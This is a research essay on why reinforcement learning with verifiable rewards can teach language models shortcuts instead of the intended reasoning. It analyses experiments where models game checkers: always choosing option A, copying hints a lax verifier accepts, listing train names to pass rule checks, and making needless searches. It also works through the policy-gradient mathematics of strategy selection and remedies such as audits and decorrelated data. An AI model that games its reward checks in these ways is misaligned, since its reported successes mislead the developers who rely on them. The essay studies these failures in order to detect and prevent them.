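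Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that this kind of failure happens in practice. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, told them which word to look up at every turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The task required no planning and contained no misleading cue. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy also fell over successive turns, partly because mistakes already in the text made further mistakes more likely. That last effect matters less in the table task, where one wrong state usually spoils the solution anyway.

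But evenly spread mistakes don't fit the coverage results, so the failures must be concentrated on particular problems. With 88% accuracy on every action, the model would solve even a ten-action problem 28% of the time, and 128 attempts would almost always include a success. Yet some problems remained unsolved after 128 attempts, even in the variation with four times the data. The same argument rules out a model that chooses at random between a reliable intended strategy and a shortcut on each attempt. Similarly, *LEAD* (2026) found that a few hard steps accounted for most of the errors language models made in long algorithmic puzzles.

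### Gaps in the table

The skewed action probabilities would create such hard steps. The pretraining set contains about 1.5 million actions, or about 75,000 from each of the 20 states, but with α = 0.3 some actions are so unlikely that they may never appear. On average, about 6% of the 400 combinations of state and action would be missing, and about one in eight would occur fewer than ten times. Because the entries in the table are random, the model can't infer the missing ones from the others.

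In the new problems, all actions are equally likely, so these combinations come up as often as any other. Roughly a third of the new problems need at least one entry the model has never seen. If the model had perfectly learned every entry that occurs at least ten times, and none of the rarer ones, it would solve a little under 40% of the new problems without looking at a context. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and nobody has measured how many examples this model needs. Still, the calculation shows that gaps in the table could account for most or all of the failures.

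The table of problem states should have almost no gaps. Actions that are rare from one state are common from another, and the problem state doesn't affect which action is chosen, so a typical combination of problem state and action occurs thousands of times. A model trained this way would tend to identify the right action but fail to predict where it leads.

The skew may also have taught the model another shortcut, with the current state as its cue. From each state, a few actions are much more common than the rest, and the model may tend to choose them even when the problem states indicate another. Qin and colleagues could then be right that the model had learned a mixture of strategies, but the contexts would not have misled it.

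### Did the model memorize its training data?

The claim that the model memorized the pretraining set is hard to reconcile with the training settings, which list a single pass through the data in batches of 64. That comes to about 3,100 updates, and Qin and colleagues separately mention about 3,000 steps. A network with a million parameters seems unlikely to remember 200,000 individual solutions after seeing each one once.

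A more plausible reading is that the model got nearly all the pretraining problems right because it had learned to solve problems of that kind. This would make the drop to 40% more informative, because if the model makes few mistakes on intact data, a general tendency to make mistakes can't explain the drop, and something about the new data must cause it. But the contexts and the actions both became uniform at the same time, so the score doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each. If the model had instead memorized the solutions, its high score on the pretraining set would be little evidence of how it solves problems.

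Testing the pretrained model on new problems generated with the same skew would help decide between these interpretations, because its score would drop sharply only if it had relied on memory.

### Changing the contexts and nothing else

The decisive test for the suspected shortcut would change only a problem's contexts and keep the starting state, the problem states, the irrelevant tokens and therefore the correct solution the same. One version would use contexts that usually accompanied the correct actions in pretraining, and another would use contexts that usually accompanied a particular wrong action at each step. If the model follows the contexts, it should do better on the first version and write those particular wrong actions on the second. If it ignores them, the results should be the same for both versions, apart from sampling noise.

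Qin and colleagues report no such test. Their evaluation set uses random contexts throughout, so its results average over helpful and misleading ones. *Spurious Tool Use* reports this kind of comparison and repeats it on an agent trained without the cue, in case the cue encouraged web searches by itself. In one pair of runs, an instruction about the format of the answer raised the rate of needless searches on mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points in the agent trained with it and by 1.5 points in the other. The equivalent control for Qin and colleagues' experiment would be a second model pretrained with uniform contexts.

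The explanations also differ in what they predict for the existing evaluation problems:

| Explanation | Attempts at the same problem | Typical first error | Effect of changing only the contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended strategy with evenly spread mistakes | almost always at least one success in 128 | any number in the solution | none |
| Intended strategy with gaps in the table | repeated failure on some problems | right action, wrong next state | none |
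| Habit of choosing the state's usual actions | repeated failure on some problems | an action common from that state | none |
| Contexts influence each action | success depends on the contexts in the prompt | the action the context suggests | errors follow the new contexts |

The third column needs no new training, because the model writes down every action and every state. Someone with the solutions could check whether the first mistake in each was a wrong action or a wrong state, and compare it with the contexts and with how common that combination was in pretraining. More than one row may apply, since a model with gaps in its table might also rely on the contexts. The proportions of the different errors would roughly indicate how much each problem contributes.

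The scores could also be split by problem length. If mistakes were spread evenly over the actions, the 40% average would combine about 53% on five-action problems with about 28% on ten-action ones. Gaps in the table and misleading contexts would also make longer problems harder, so this comparison could not tell those explanations apart. But a model that chose one of two strategies for each whole problem, always succeeding with one and always failing with the other, would score the same at every length.

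To find out how much of the drop to 40% each skew causes, one could pretrain four models: one with both skews, one with only the contexts skewed, one with only the actions skewed, and one with neither. If the model with skewed actions and uniform contexts still solved only about 40% of new problems, the contexts could hardly be the main reason for the failures. If it solved nearly all of them, the shortcut would be a much better explanation. The experiment would take little computing, since pretraining took Qin and colleagues about three minutes on a single graphics processor and reinforcement learning about ten.

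## When the reward can tell the two strategies apart

Qin and colleagues randomized the contexts before they began reinforcement learning. If the contexts had still predicted the actions, a model could have earned some of its reward by following them, and a good result would have been weaker evidence that it had learned the intended strategy. Interpreting a test score therefore requires knowing whether a spurious cue still predicts the actions in the training problems and whether it does in the test problems.

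### What "held-out" leaves open

Held-out problems are ones the model has not trained on, whatever distribution they come from. The cue still predicts the answer in new problems from the pretraining distribution, but problems that researchers held out only from reinforcement learning may come from a different distribution, where the cue no longer predicts the answer.

The term "i.i.d." is ambiguous in the same way. Qin and colleagues use it to mean that the same process generated their reinforcement learning problems and their test problems. They note that this process can differ from the one that generated the pretraining data, as it did in their experiment.

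Suppose the problems are multiple-choice with four options, and the intended strategy gets 90% of them right. The cue points to the right option 90% of the time in intact data, but in decorrelated data it does so only 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

| The model uses | Score with the cue intact | Score with the cue decorrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only the intended strategy | 90% | 90% |
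| each strategy half the time | 90% | 57.5% |
| only the shortcut | 90% | 25% |

If the cue predicts the correct answer in both reinforcement learning and the test, a score of 90% shows only that the model has a strategy that works when it does. A larger test of the same kind would measure the score more precisely but still wouldn't show which strategy the model uses.

If the cue is broken in both, a score of 90% shows that the model can solve the problems without it. The model might have scored 90% before reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show that the training taught it to do so. The model might also be relying on other cues that nobody thought to remove.

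If the cue is intact in reinforcement learning but broken in the test, a score of 90% shows that the model kept to the intended strategy even though the shortcut would have earned just as much reward. A score near 25% shows that it relies on the shortcut. This combination is the best way to find out what training on intact data does.

Qin and colleagues compare their setup to MATH, whose training and test questions also come from one source. But they randomized the contexts in their setup, and nobody has randomized whatever cues MATH contains. If the people who wrote the MATH questions had habits that give away answers, those habits would appear in both the training and test questions, and a high test score would not rule out that a model had used them.

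### The argument that the reward cannot choose

The case against training on intact data has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. On intact data, the intended strategy and the shortcut mostly give the same answers.
3. So the reward cannot favour the intended strategy.

The first premise is true by construction for most RLVR in mathematics. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), a paper on telling real faces from fakes, expresses the expected reward as the probability of a right answer from sound reasoning plus the probability of a right answer from a shortcut. A model that gets 60% of answers right through sound reasoning and 30% through a shortcut earns the same expected reward as one that gets 10% and 80%.

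Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a related case, where the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They proved that the training record has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because the checker treats them alike. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer and reward, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot tell the two situations apart, and no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the correct ones.

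These are worst-case results, and someone who knows what shortcuts tend to look like can do better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured how firmly a model had settled on its answer after each step of its written reasoning. The model tended to settle early when its solution depended on a hidden hint. Their score correctly ranked pairs of one hint-dependent and one genuine solution about 87% of the time. The method relies on the assumption that a model settles early when it takes a shortcut, which the rewards could not have confirmed.

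A wrong answer that passes also differs from a right answer reached by a shortcut. Whether an answer is correct depends on the problem, so information about the model can't settle it. Researchers can investigate which strategy the model used by changing the cue or examining the network, but they can't tell from the rewards alone.

The second premise needs more care, because "mostly" leaves room for exceptions. With s, a and b as before (the intended strategy's share, its execution reliability and the shortcut's), the average reward is

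b + s·(a − b)

Using the intended strategy more often raises the reward if a is larger than b and lowers it if a is smaller. On intact data, b is how often the cue is right.

Suppose the cue gives the right answer on 90% of problems and the intended strategy always does. Every answer to those 90% is right, so GRPO makes no updates from them. All the updates come from the other 10%, where only the intended strategy earns a reward. The conclusion is then false, because a few exceptions are enough for the reward to favour the intended strategy, provided the model sometimes uses that strategy on them.

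Now suppose the model makes mistakes on 20% of problems when it uses the intended strategy. The shortcut does better by 20 points where the cue is right, and the intended strategy does better by 80 points where the cue is wrong. The intended strategy's average advantage is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 80 = −10 points, so the shortcut earns more reward. The argument understates the problem in this case, because the two strategies earn different rewards and the wrong one earns more.

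In the synthetic experiment, even intact problems would have favoured the intended strategy, because a model using only the contexts could rarely have solved a whole problem. The contexts could still have helped when the model's prediction of a single action was uncertain, and randomising them removed that benefit.

Reinforcement learning can also favour one strategy when both earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues taught Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so the checker accepted copied hints. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test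 prompts, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. This happened partly because all the answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can raise the probability of copied hints even more.

### When option A is always right

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested what happens when a cue that holds in training is broken at test time. They turned grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection into four-option questions. In one training set the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position was random. The two sets were otherwise identical, with the same 1,266 questions and answers. They trained models from three families with GRPO and tested them on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

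Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% after training with the answer in random positions. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, scored 82% after training with random positions and 31% after training with the answer always at A.

Always choosing A earned the full reward in training, so b was 100%, and a model that made any mistakes in the mathematics would have earned more by taking the shortcut. Yet the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and rarely fell back on A. A reward that doesn't favour the intended strategy may still leave it in place. One possible reason is that when a model makes few mistakes, the shortcut can add little reward, and many groups of answers are entirely right and so produce no update. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that size alone doesn't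 determine which models are susceptible.

The training schedule may also have favored the shortcut. The models first learned to give only a letter, then the letter followed by their reasoning, and finally their reasoning followed by the letter. In the first two stages, a model had to choose a letter before writing any reasoning, which greatly handicaps the intended strategy but not the shortcut.

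Some models kept doing the mathematics but ignored the result. After training with the correct answer always at A, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option on 66% of test questions even though its reasoning supported the right one, as judged by a language model. The rate was 6% after training with the correct answer in random positions. A simpler check, which looked for the right number in the reasoning, found rates of 19% and 0%, respectively. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but both measures show that the model sometimes kept part of the intended strategy and used the shortcut at the final step.

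Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure when they hid the answer to each mathematics question in its index number. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reward rose during training, but the model did badly when the number was missing or misleading. They kept training until its reward exceeded that of a model trained without hints, so the experiment shows that RLVR can teach this shortcut but not how often it would.

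### The shortcut screening theorem

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, present the argument as a theorem. They divide each input into features needed for the reasoning (C), shortcut features (S) and noise. R is the reward, 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if not. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- On the training data, R is independent of C given S. Once you know the shortcut features, the reasoning features tell you nothing more about the reward.
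- S is much easier to learn than C, as measured by how many examples a model needs to learn each one from random starting weights.

The theorem concludes that training on outcomes "admits" a solution whose internal representation, Z, depends almost entirely on S. In that solution,

I(Z; C | S) = 0

where I is the conditional mutual information, here the amount Z reveals about C to someone who already knows S.

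Nearly all of this follows directly from the assumptions. If Z is computed from S alone, it can't contain any information about C beyond what S contains, so the equation is true by definition. The first assumption makes S sufficient for predicting the reward. The remaining claim, that training favours the shortcut, follows from the second assumption and the idea, which the proof takes as given, that gradient descent favours whatever is easier to learn.

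The first assumption is also hard to satisfy. If the cue is wrong on 10% of problems and the reasoning features C reveal which ones, then C carries extra information about whether following the cue will be rewarded. Because R depends on the model's own answers, the assumption can fail even with a perfect cue. A model that uses the intended strategy will fail more often on problems with harder reasoning, so C helps predict its reward. The assumption is most plausible for a model that already follows the shortcut.

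The comparison in the second assumption applies to learning from random starting weights, but reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, which may already have the intended strategy. The larger Qwen2.5 models in the option A experiment may already have had it.

In a companion result, a model relies only on S, which agrees with the correct reasoning on a fraction η of the possible kinds of problem. If the model's average loss on the other kinds is at least δ, its overall loss on a broad test is at least (1 − η)·δ. More intact data doesn't lower this bound because it doesn't change η. The result is sound, but it applies only to a model that has already settled on the shortcut.

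To test their account, Chen and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic in 472 MATH problems, for example by having addition come before multiplication. Qwen2.5-7B trained with outcome rewards scored 79% on the original problems and 44% on the altered ones. When trained with rewards for individual steps, it scored 81% and 73%. Two other models showed the same pattern, with smaller benefits. Checking the steps clearly helped, but the comparison is weaker evidence on whether outcome rewards create shortcuts, because the usual order of operations is correct on ordinary problems and models already learn it in pretraining.

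### Does reinforcement learning prefer easier features?

The theorem assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) varied how easy it was to learn, using GPT-2, now a very old model. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and another language model scored the sentiment of what it wrote. GPT-2 earned a reward for positive text if the prompt had a certain feature and for negative text if it didn't.

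In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the cue was an opening "A". Prompts began with "A film review" or "Movie review", so a model could earn the reward by using either one. The researchers then added counterexamples that began with "A movie review", which had the cue but not the intended feature.

To measure how hard each feature was for GPT-2 to detect, they counted the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels with the help of a trained classifier. Fewer bits mean an easier feature. A ratio below 1 in the table means the cue was easier to detect than the intended feature.

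| Intended feature | Cue | Bits for cue ÷ bits for intended feature | Counterexamples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even number of spaces near the start | opening dash | 0.19 | 50% of the data |
| high score out of ten | the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film", not "movie" | opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| opening dash | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

In the last row, the model learned the intended feature from intact data alone. The reward did not favor that feature, but the cue was so hard to detect that the intended feature was easier to learn. In the first row, where the two features swapped roles, the model needed half of the 24,576 training prompts to be counterexamples to learn the intended feature.

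The last column covers only prompts that have the cue but lack the intended feature. Most models did poorly on prompts with the intended feature but no cue, even after training on many counterexamples. Such prompts never appeared in training, and the models may have learned to handle each familiar kind of prompt separately. A model can therefore give up a shortcut on one kind of problem without learning the intended rule.

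Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model did badly on ordinary prompts with neither feature, so their results come from training that had broadly succeeded.

### Planted cues and unnecessary searches

A shortcut can also affect an intermediate step. In *Spurious Tool Use*, tags that had accompanied factual questions in training raised needless web searches on mathematics problems by up to 39.2 points. If the agent ignores the search results and still answers correctly, a reward for the final answer is the same as if it had not searched.

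The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, using a separate run for each cue. Training lasted 30 steps, enough to go through the questions about twice. To vary the strength of the correlation, they changed the percentage of the cue's appearances that went with searching. The cue here was an instruction to put the final answer in tags:

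| Cue's appearances that went with searching | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. On both sets, the effect almost disappeared between 80% and 70%. Agents trained without any cue showed differences of about two points in either direction, so the effects at 80% and above are much larger than this noise. But each row comes from a single training run, and the threshold might be different in another run or for other cues.

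The shortcut appeared only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. This may be why the code-related tags on mathematics problems had so little effect. This pattern fits the idea that a cue gains influence when it accompanies behaviour that earns more reward.

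The tags also differed in meaning, so the researchers swapped them. Code-related tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. To have a large effect, the cue apparently also had to suggest the tool. But the experiment compared only one well-learned tool with one poorly learned one, so it can't separate the effect of skill from the other differences between searching and running code. It would be more convincing to train the agent on mathematics until it improved and then repeat the test.

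The shortcut reduced accuracy on some mathematics problems. The agent trained with the answer tags solved 81.6% of GSM8K problems when the tags were present and 93.4% when they were absent. An agent trained without the tags scored 89.2% either way. In the fully correlated training set, the tags never appeared on a mathematics problem, so the agent could not lose reward during training by using the shortcut on one.

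### Re-testing a rule on renamed objects

The reward can also separate two strategies by testing the same answer again under different conditions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, the rule might be that trains with a red car go east.

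A model can also answer by listing the trains that go east. An ordinary checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every direction is correct, so the list passes. The trains' names are the cue here, since they identify the right directions in this puzzle but are unrelated to the rule.

The researchers' stricter checker renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and then applies the answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions "train 0" fails because no train has that name any more.

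Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the ordinary check but failed the strict one, while the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. Models trained without RLVR gave none. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the GPT-5 models. Olmo-3-32B was trained with RLVR and also gave none, but a later version with more RLVR training gave 13.

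Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the strict checker, keeping everything else the same. The copy trained with the ordinary checker improved equally under both checks for about 250 steps. After that, its ordinary score kept rising while its strict score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is good evidence that the ordinary checker caused the shortcut, although it comes from one kind of puzzle and a fairly small model.

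Renaming removes only shortcuts that depend on names. If the intended rule were based on colour, but every eastbound train in a puzzle also happened to have a short car, a rule based on short cars would pass both checks. Catching it would require new trains for which the two rules give different answers.

### Decorrelated problems, penalties and audits

Shuffling the options directly counters a position cue, because always choosing A then earns a reward only a quarter of the time. Mishra and colleagues took the models that had learned the shortcut and trained them for 200 more GRPO steps on questions with shuffled options. The share of cases where sound reasoning led to a wrong choice fell from 66% to about 1% in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 43% to 25% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

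Recovery on the training task also didn't guarantee recovery elsewhere. On 50 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, compared with 24–32% for runs that had never trained on the biased questions. The sample is small, but the difference is large. The number of decorrelated problems a model needs depends on how the updates shift its strategies.

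The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* is a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. A language model judges whether each call was necessary, and the agent loses 0.5 points for each one that was not, so a right answer with two unnecessary searches scores zero. For the tag that had caused the largest effect, the search rate on tagged GSM8K problems was 0.2% for an agent trained with the penalty and 40.1% for one trained without it. Accuracy was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% without it.

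These figures come from mathematics problems, where the ideal number of searches is zero. An agent that had become reluctant to search at all would do just as well on these problems, so the figures don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches. Using the penalty also requires knowing which step to watch, whereas shuffling the options works against a position cue without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning.

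Moya and colleagues added audits to the digit task, in which GRPO alone had left only 2.2% of answers correct. An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method uses the results to make accepted wrong answers less likely, and adjusts the update so that, in theory, the overall acceptance rate keeps growing as fast as before. Final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a random quarter were. A program could carry out these audits because the rules determined every digit, but developers lack a complete check for many real tasks.

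## How policy gradients shift the balance between strategies

The intended strategy earns a higher reward than the shortcut on decorrelated problems, but how quickly and how far the model changes also depend on the rule that turns rewards into updates. GRPO and most other RLVR algorithms are policy gradient methods, which change each of the model's parameters in proportion to how much a small change in that parameter would raise the average reward.

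Suppose a model starts with these two strategies:

| | Share | Success on intact problems | Success on decorrelated problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended strategy | 0.4 | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 95% | 5% |

The shortcut does slightly better where the cue still works and nearly always fails where it doesn't.

### Two strategies with one score each

Suppose also that training can change only how often the model picks each strategy. Each strategy has a score, θ₁ for the intended strategy and θ₂ for the shortcut, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares:

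w₁ = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂), w₂ = 1 − w₁

If the strategies succeed at rates r₁ and r₂, the mean reward is

J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

A small increase in θ₁ raises w₁ by w₁w₂ times that increase and lowers w₂ by the same amount. It therefore raises J by w₁w₂(r₁ − r₂) times the increase. For θ₂, the effect has the same size and the opposite sign. Gradient ascent moves the two scores at these rates. Their difference, θ₁ − θ₂, equals the log-odds ln(w₁/w₂), so the log-odds change at the rate

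2·w₁·w₂·(r₁ − r₂)

On decorrelated problems, r₁ − r₂ is 0.85 and the rate starts at 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.41. The mean reward starts at 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39 and approaches 0.90 as the shortcut disappears. Selecting between the two strategies can't raise it above 0.90, because the intended strategy still fails on 10% of problems. Any further gain has to come from more reliable execution or a new strategy.

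Training on intact problems shifts the model toward the shortcut, because r₁ − r₂ is −0.05. The shift is 17 times slower than the one on decorrelated problems, but in a long enough run the model would stop using the intended strategy entirely. The training reward would rise only from 0.93 to 0.95, while the score on decorrelated problems would fall from 0.39 to 0.05.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the same derivation works for any number of strategies. A strategy's score changes at the rate w(r − J), so it rises when the strategy succeeds more often than the model does on average. They also prove that every strategy except the best, or those tied for best, eventually vanishes.

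### Why a rare strategy grows slowly

The factor w₁w₂ slows the growth of rare strategies. A strategy with a 1% share appears in one attempt in a hundred, so few updates involve it. Natural gradient ascent removes this slowdown by measuring the size of a step by the change in the model's output probabilities instead of the change in the scores. The factor 2w₁w₂ then drops out, and the log-odds change at the rate r₁ − r₂ regardless of the shares. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a fitter variant spreads through a population.

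The table shows how long the intended strategy takes to reach a 50% share when all the problems are decorrelated. The time units are arbitrary and differ between the two methods, so only times in the same column are comparable.

| Starting share | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 64 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 596 | 8.1 |

Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% makes the wait about nine times as long with plain policy gradients, but only 1.5 times as long with natural policy gradients.

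It is less clear which column GRPO resembles. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) both derive replicator-type equations that approximate GRPO when steps are small. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) calculates that an idealized GRPO passes through nearly the same sequence of shares as natural gradient ascent. Liu compares the two methods at points where the shares are equally concentrated, not at equal times, so the calculation doesn't show whether they move at the same speed.

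With small groups, GRPO should behave more like the plain gradient when a strategy is very rare. If only the rare strategy succeeds, a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.6. The strategy then grows about 2.6 times as fast as under the plain gradient, but its growth speed is still proportional to its share because most groups contain no success.

### How many decorrelated problems are enough

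Real training sets may contain both kinds of problem. If a fraction d of them is decorrelated, the shortcut's success rate is

0.95·(1 − d) + 0.05·d = 0.95 − 0.90·d

The intended strategy, with success rate q on both kinds, gains only if q is higher than this, which means

d > (0.95 − q) / 0.90

About 6% of the problems have to be decorrelated when q = 0.9, and 50% when q = 0.5. A model that often makes mistakes when carrying out the intended strategy therefore needs far more decorrelated problems than one that rarely does.

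Just above the threshold, training shifts the model toward the intended strategy slowly. With q = 0.9 and 10% of the problems decorrelated, the intended strategy's advantage is only 4 percentage points, compared with 85 when all the problems are decorrelated. The threshold can also move during training. If the model gets better at carrying out the intended strategy, q rises and the threshold falls, so a run that at first favours the shortcut could later favour the intended strategy. But the intended strategy may have become rare by then, and it would grow slowly.

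### What GRPO reinforces

GRPO has access only to answers and their rewards, not to strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) worked out how GRPO affects any feature that an answer may or may not have, such as a phrase, a type of step or a strategy.

Take a group of G answers to one problem, of which n are right. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so GRPO's advantage is √((G − n)/n) for each right answer and −√(n/(G − n)) for each wrong one. If k₊ of the right answers and k₋ of the wrong answers have the feature, their advantages add up to

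√(n(G − n)) · [k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)]

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers, so the sign depends on the brackets. GRPO reinforces a feature if it is more common among a problem's successes than among its failures, and suppresses it if it is less common. This analysis ignores GRPO's cap on update size and its penalty for drifting from the reference model.

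Suppose three of eight answers are right, and a pointless step appears in two of the right answers and four of the wrong ones. The term in brackets is 2/3 − 4/5 ≈ −0.13, so GRPO makes the step less likely even though most of the right answers include it. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its own right answers, would train it to copy the step too. The two methods change the model in the same direction when there are very many samples and very small updates, and they differ because training repeatedly uses small samples.

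In the example with two strategies, on decorrelated problems the intended strategy produces 92% of the right answers and 7% of the wrong answers, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On intact problems it produces 39% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong answers, so GRPO suppresses it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also slightly changes the threshold for decorrelated problems. It gives extra weight to groups with one or two failures, which are common on intact problems. But more than half of the groups of eight on intact problems have only correct answers and contribute nothing. If all problems of the same kind are equally hard, the two effects together raise the threshold at the starting shares from about 6% to 7%.

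### What the penalty for drifting would preserve

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's answers, where π is the probability the model now gives to an answer and π_ref the probability it gave before. If the model could set the probability of every answer to a problem freely, the best balance between reward and penalty would be

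π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Two answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their odds relative to each other stay as they were. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter, which raises the total probability of accepted answers but doesn't change the mix among them.

On an intact problem in the example, 36% of all answers are right answers from the intended strategy and 57% are right answers from the shortcut. With a very small β, the optimum gives nearly all the probability to right answers but keeps the ratio at 36 to 57, so the intended strategy produces 39% of them. On a decorrelated problem, the ratio is 36 to 3, so the intended strategy produces 92%. The remaining 8% are right answers the shortcut reaches by chance, which filtering does not remove.

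The result is different if training can choose between strategies but can't separate a strategy's successes from its failures. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed. The optimum then multiplies each strategy's share by e^(r/β), where r is its success rate. With β at 0.001, which the paper gives as typical, an advantage of 5 percentage points in success rate multiplies the shortcut's odds on intact problems by e⁵⁰, which practically eliminates the intended strategy. Whether intact data preserve the mixture therefore depends on how finely training can distinguish between individual answers. A real model probably falls between the two cases.

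### The rich get richer

A training run may stop long before it reaches an optimum, and many runs use little or no KL penalty. The route then matters, and plain softmax gradients don't keep the odds between equally successful strategies fixed. If two strategies both succeed at rate r, the log-odds between them change at the rate

(w₁ − w₂)(r − J)

When two strategies both earn an average reward of r, the model's overall average reward J is below r as long as it also uses some worse strategy. The more common of the two then keeps gaining probability relative to the other. If the model uses only those two, J equals r and this shift stops.

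Suppose a model uses the shortcut in 50% of attempts and the intended strategy in 30%, both succeed 90% of the time, and the other 20% of attempts use strategies that always fail. By the time those strategies are down to 1% of attempts, plain gradient ascent has brought the shortcut to 78% and the intended strategy to 21%. Natural gradient ascent would have kept the original ratio between the two, giving about 62% and 37%.

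Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two strategies are equally good, the gap in how often the model uses them widens for as long as policy gradient training continues. The balance therefore shifts towards whichever strategy the model used more often before reinforcement learning.

### Real models have no separate dial

One objection to all these equations is that a language model has no parameter that sets how often it uses a shortcut. Its answers to all problems depend on the same network, so an update from one problem changes the answers to others. The update can change both how often the model picks a strategy and how reliably it carries that strategy out.

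Fine-tuning can give a model something close to such a dial. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions with the label A and refused those with the label B, while Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions with the label A, the model nearly always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. This result fits the selection model well, but the fine-tuned model's first words identified its strategy, which isn't the case for ordinary models.

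An exact formula describes how the probability of an answer changes under gradient ascent in the general case. Each training problem contributes a term that depends on which of its answers earned a reward and whether making those answers more likely would move the parameters in a direction that also favours the answer in question. If that direction neither favours nor disfavours the answer, the problem has no effect. If each problem had its own parameters, only the term from the answer's own problem would remain. Liu proved that, in this case, exact gradient ascent never makes the model worse at any training problem. When problems share strategies, gradient ascent can make the model worse at some of them. For example, training on intact problems can lower the score on decorrelated ones.

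### A wrong answer accepted on one problem or on all

Li and colleagues measured the effect of sharing in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model multiplied two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and could answer with any of the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At one extreme, the accepted wrong answer was different for every prompt, and at the other, it was the same for all 64. The checker made the same number of errors in both cases.

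Before reinforcement learning, the model's average probability of answering correctly was 44%, and 12.8% of the answers that earned reward were wrong. When the reward accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, this share fell to 2.5% during training and true accuracy reached 97%. When the reward accepted the same wrong answer for every prompt, the share rose to 16.0% and true accuracy reached only 84%.

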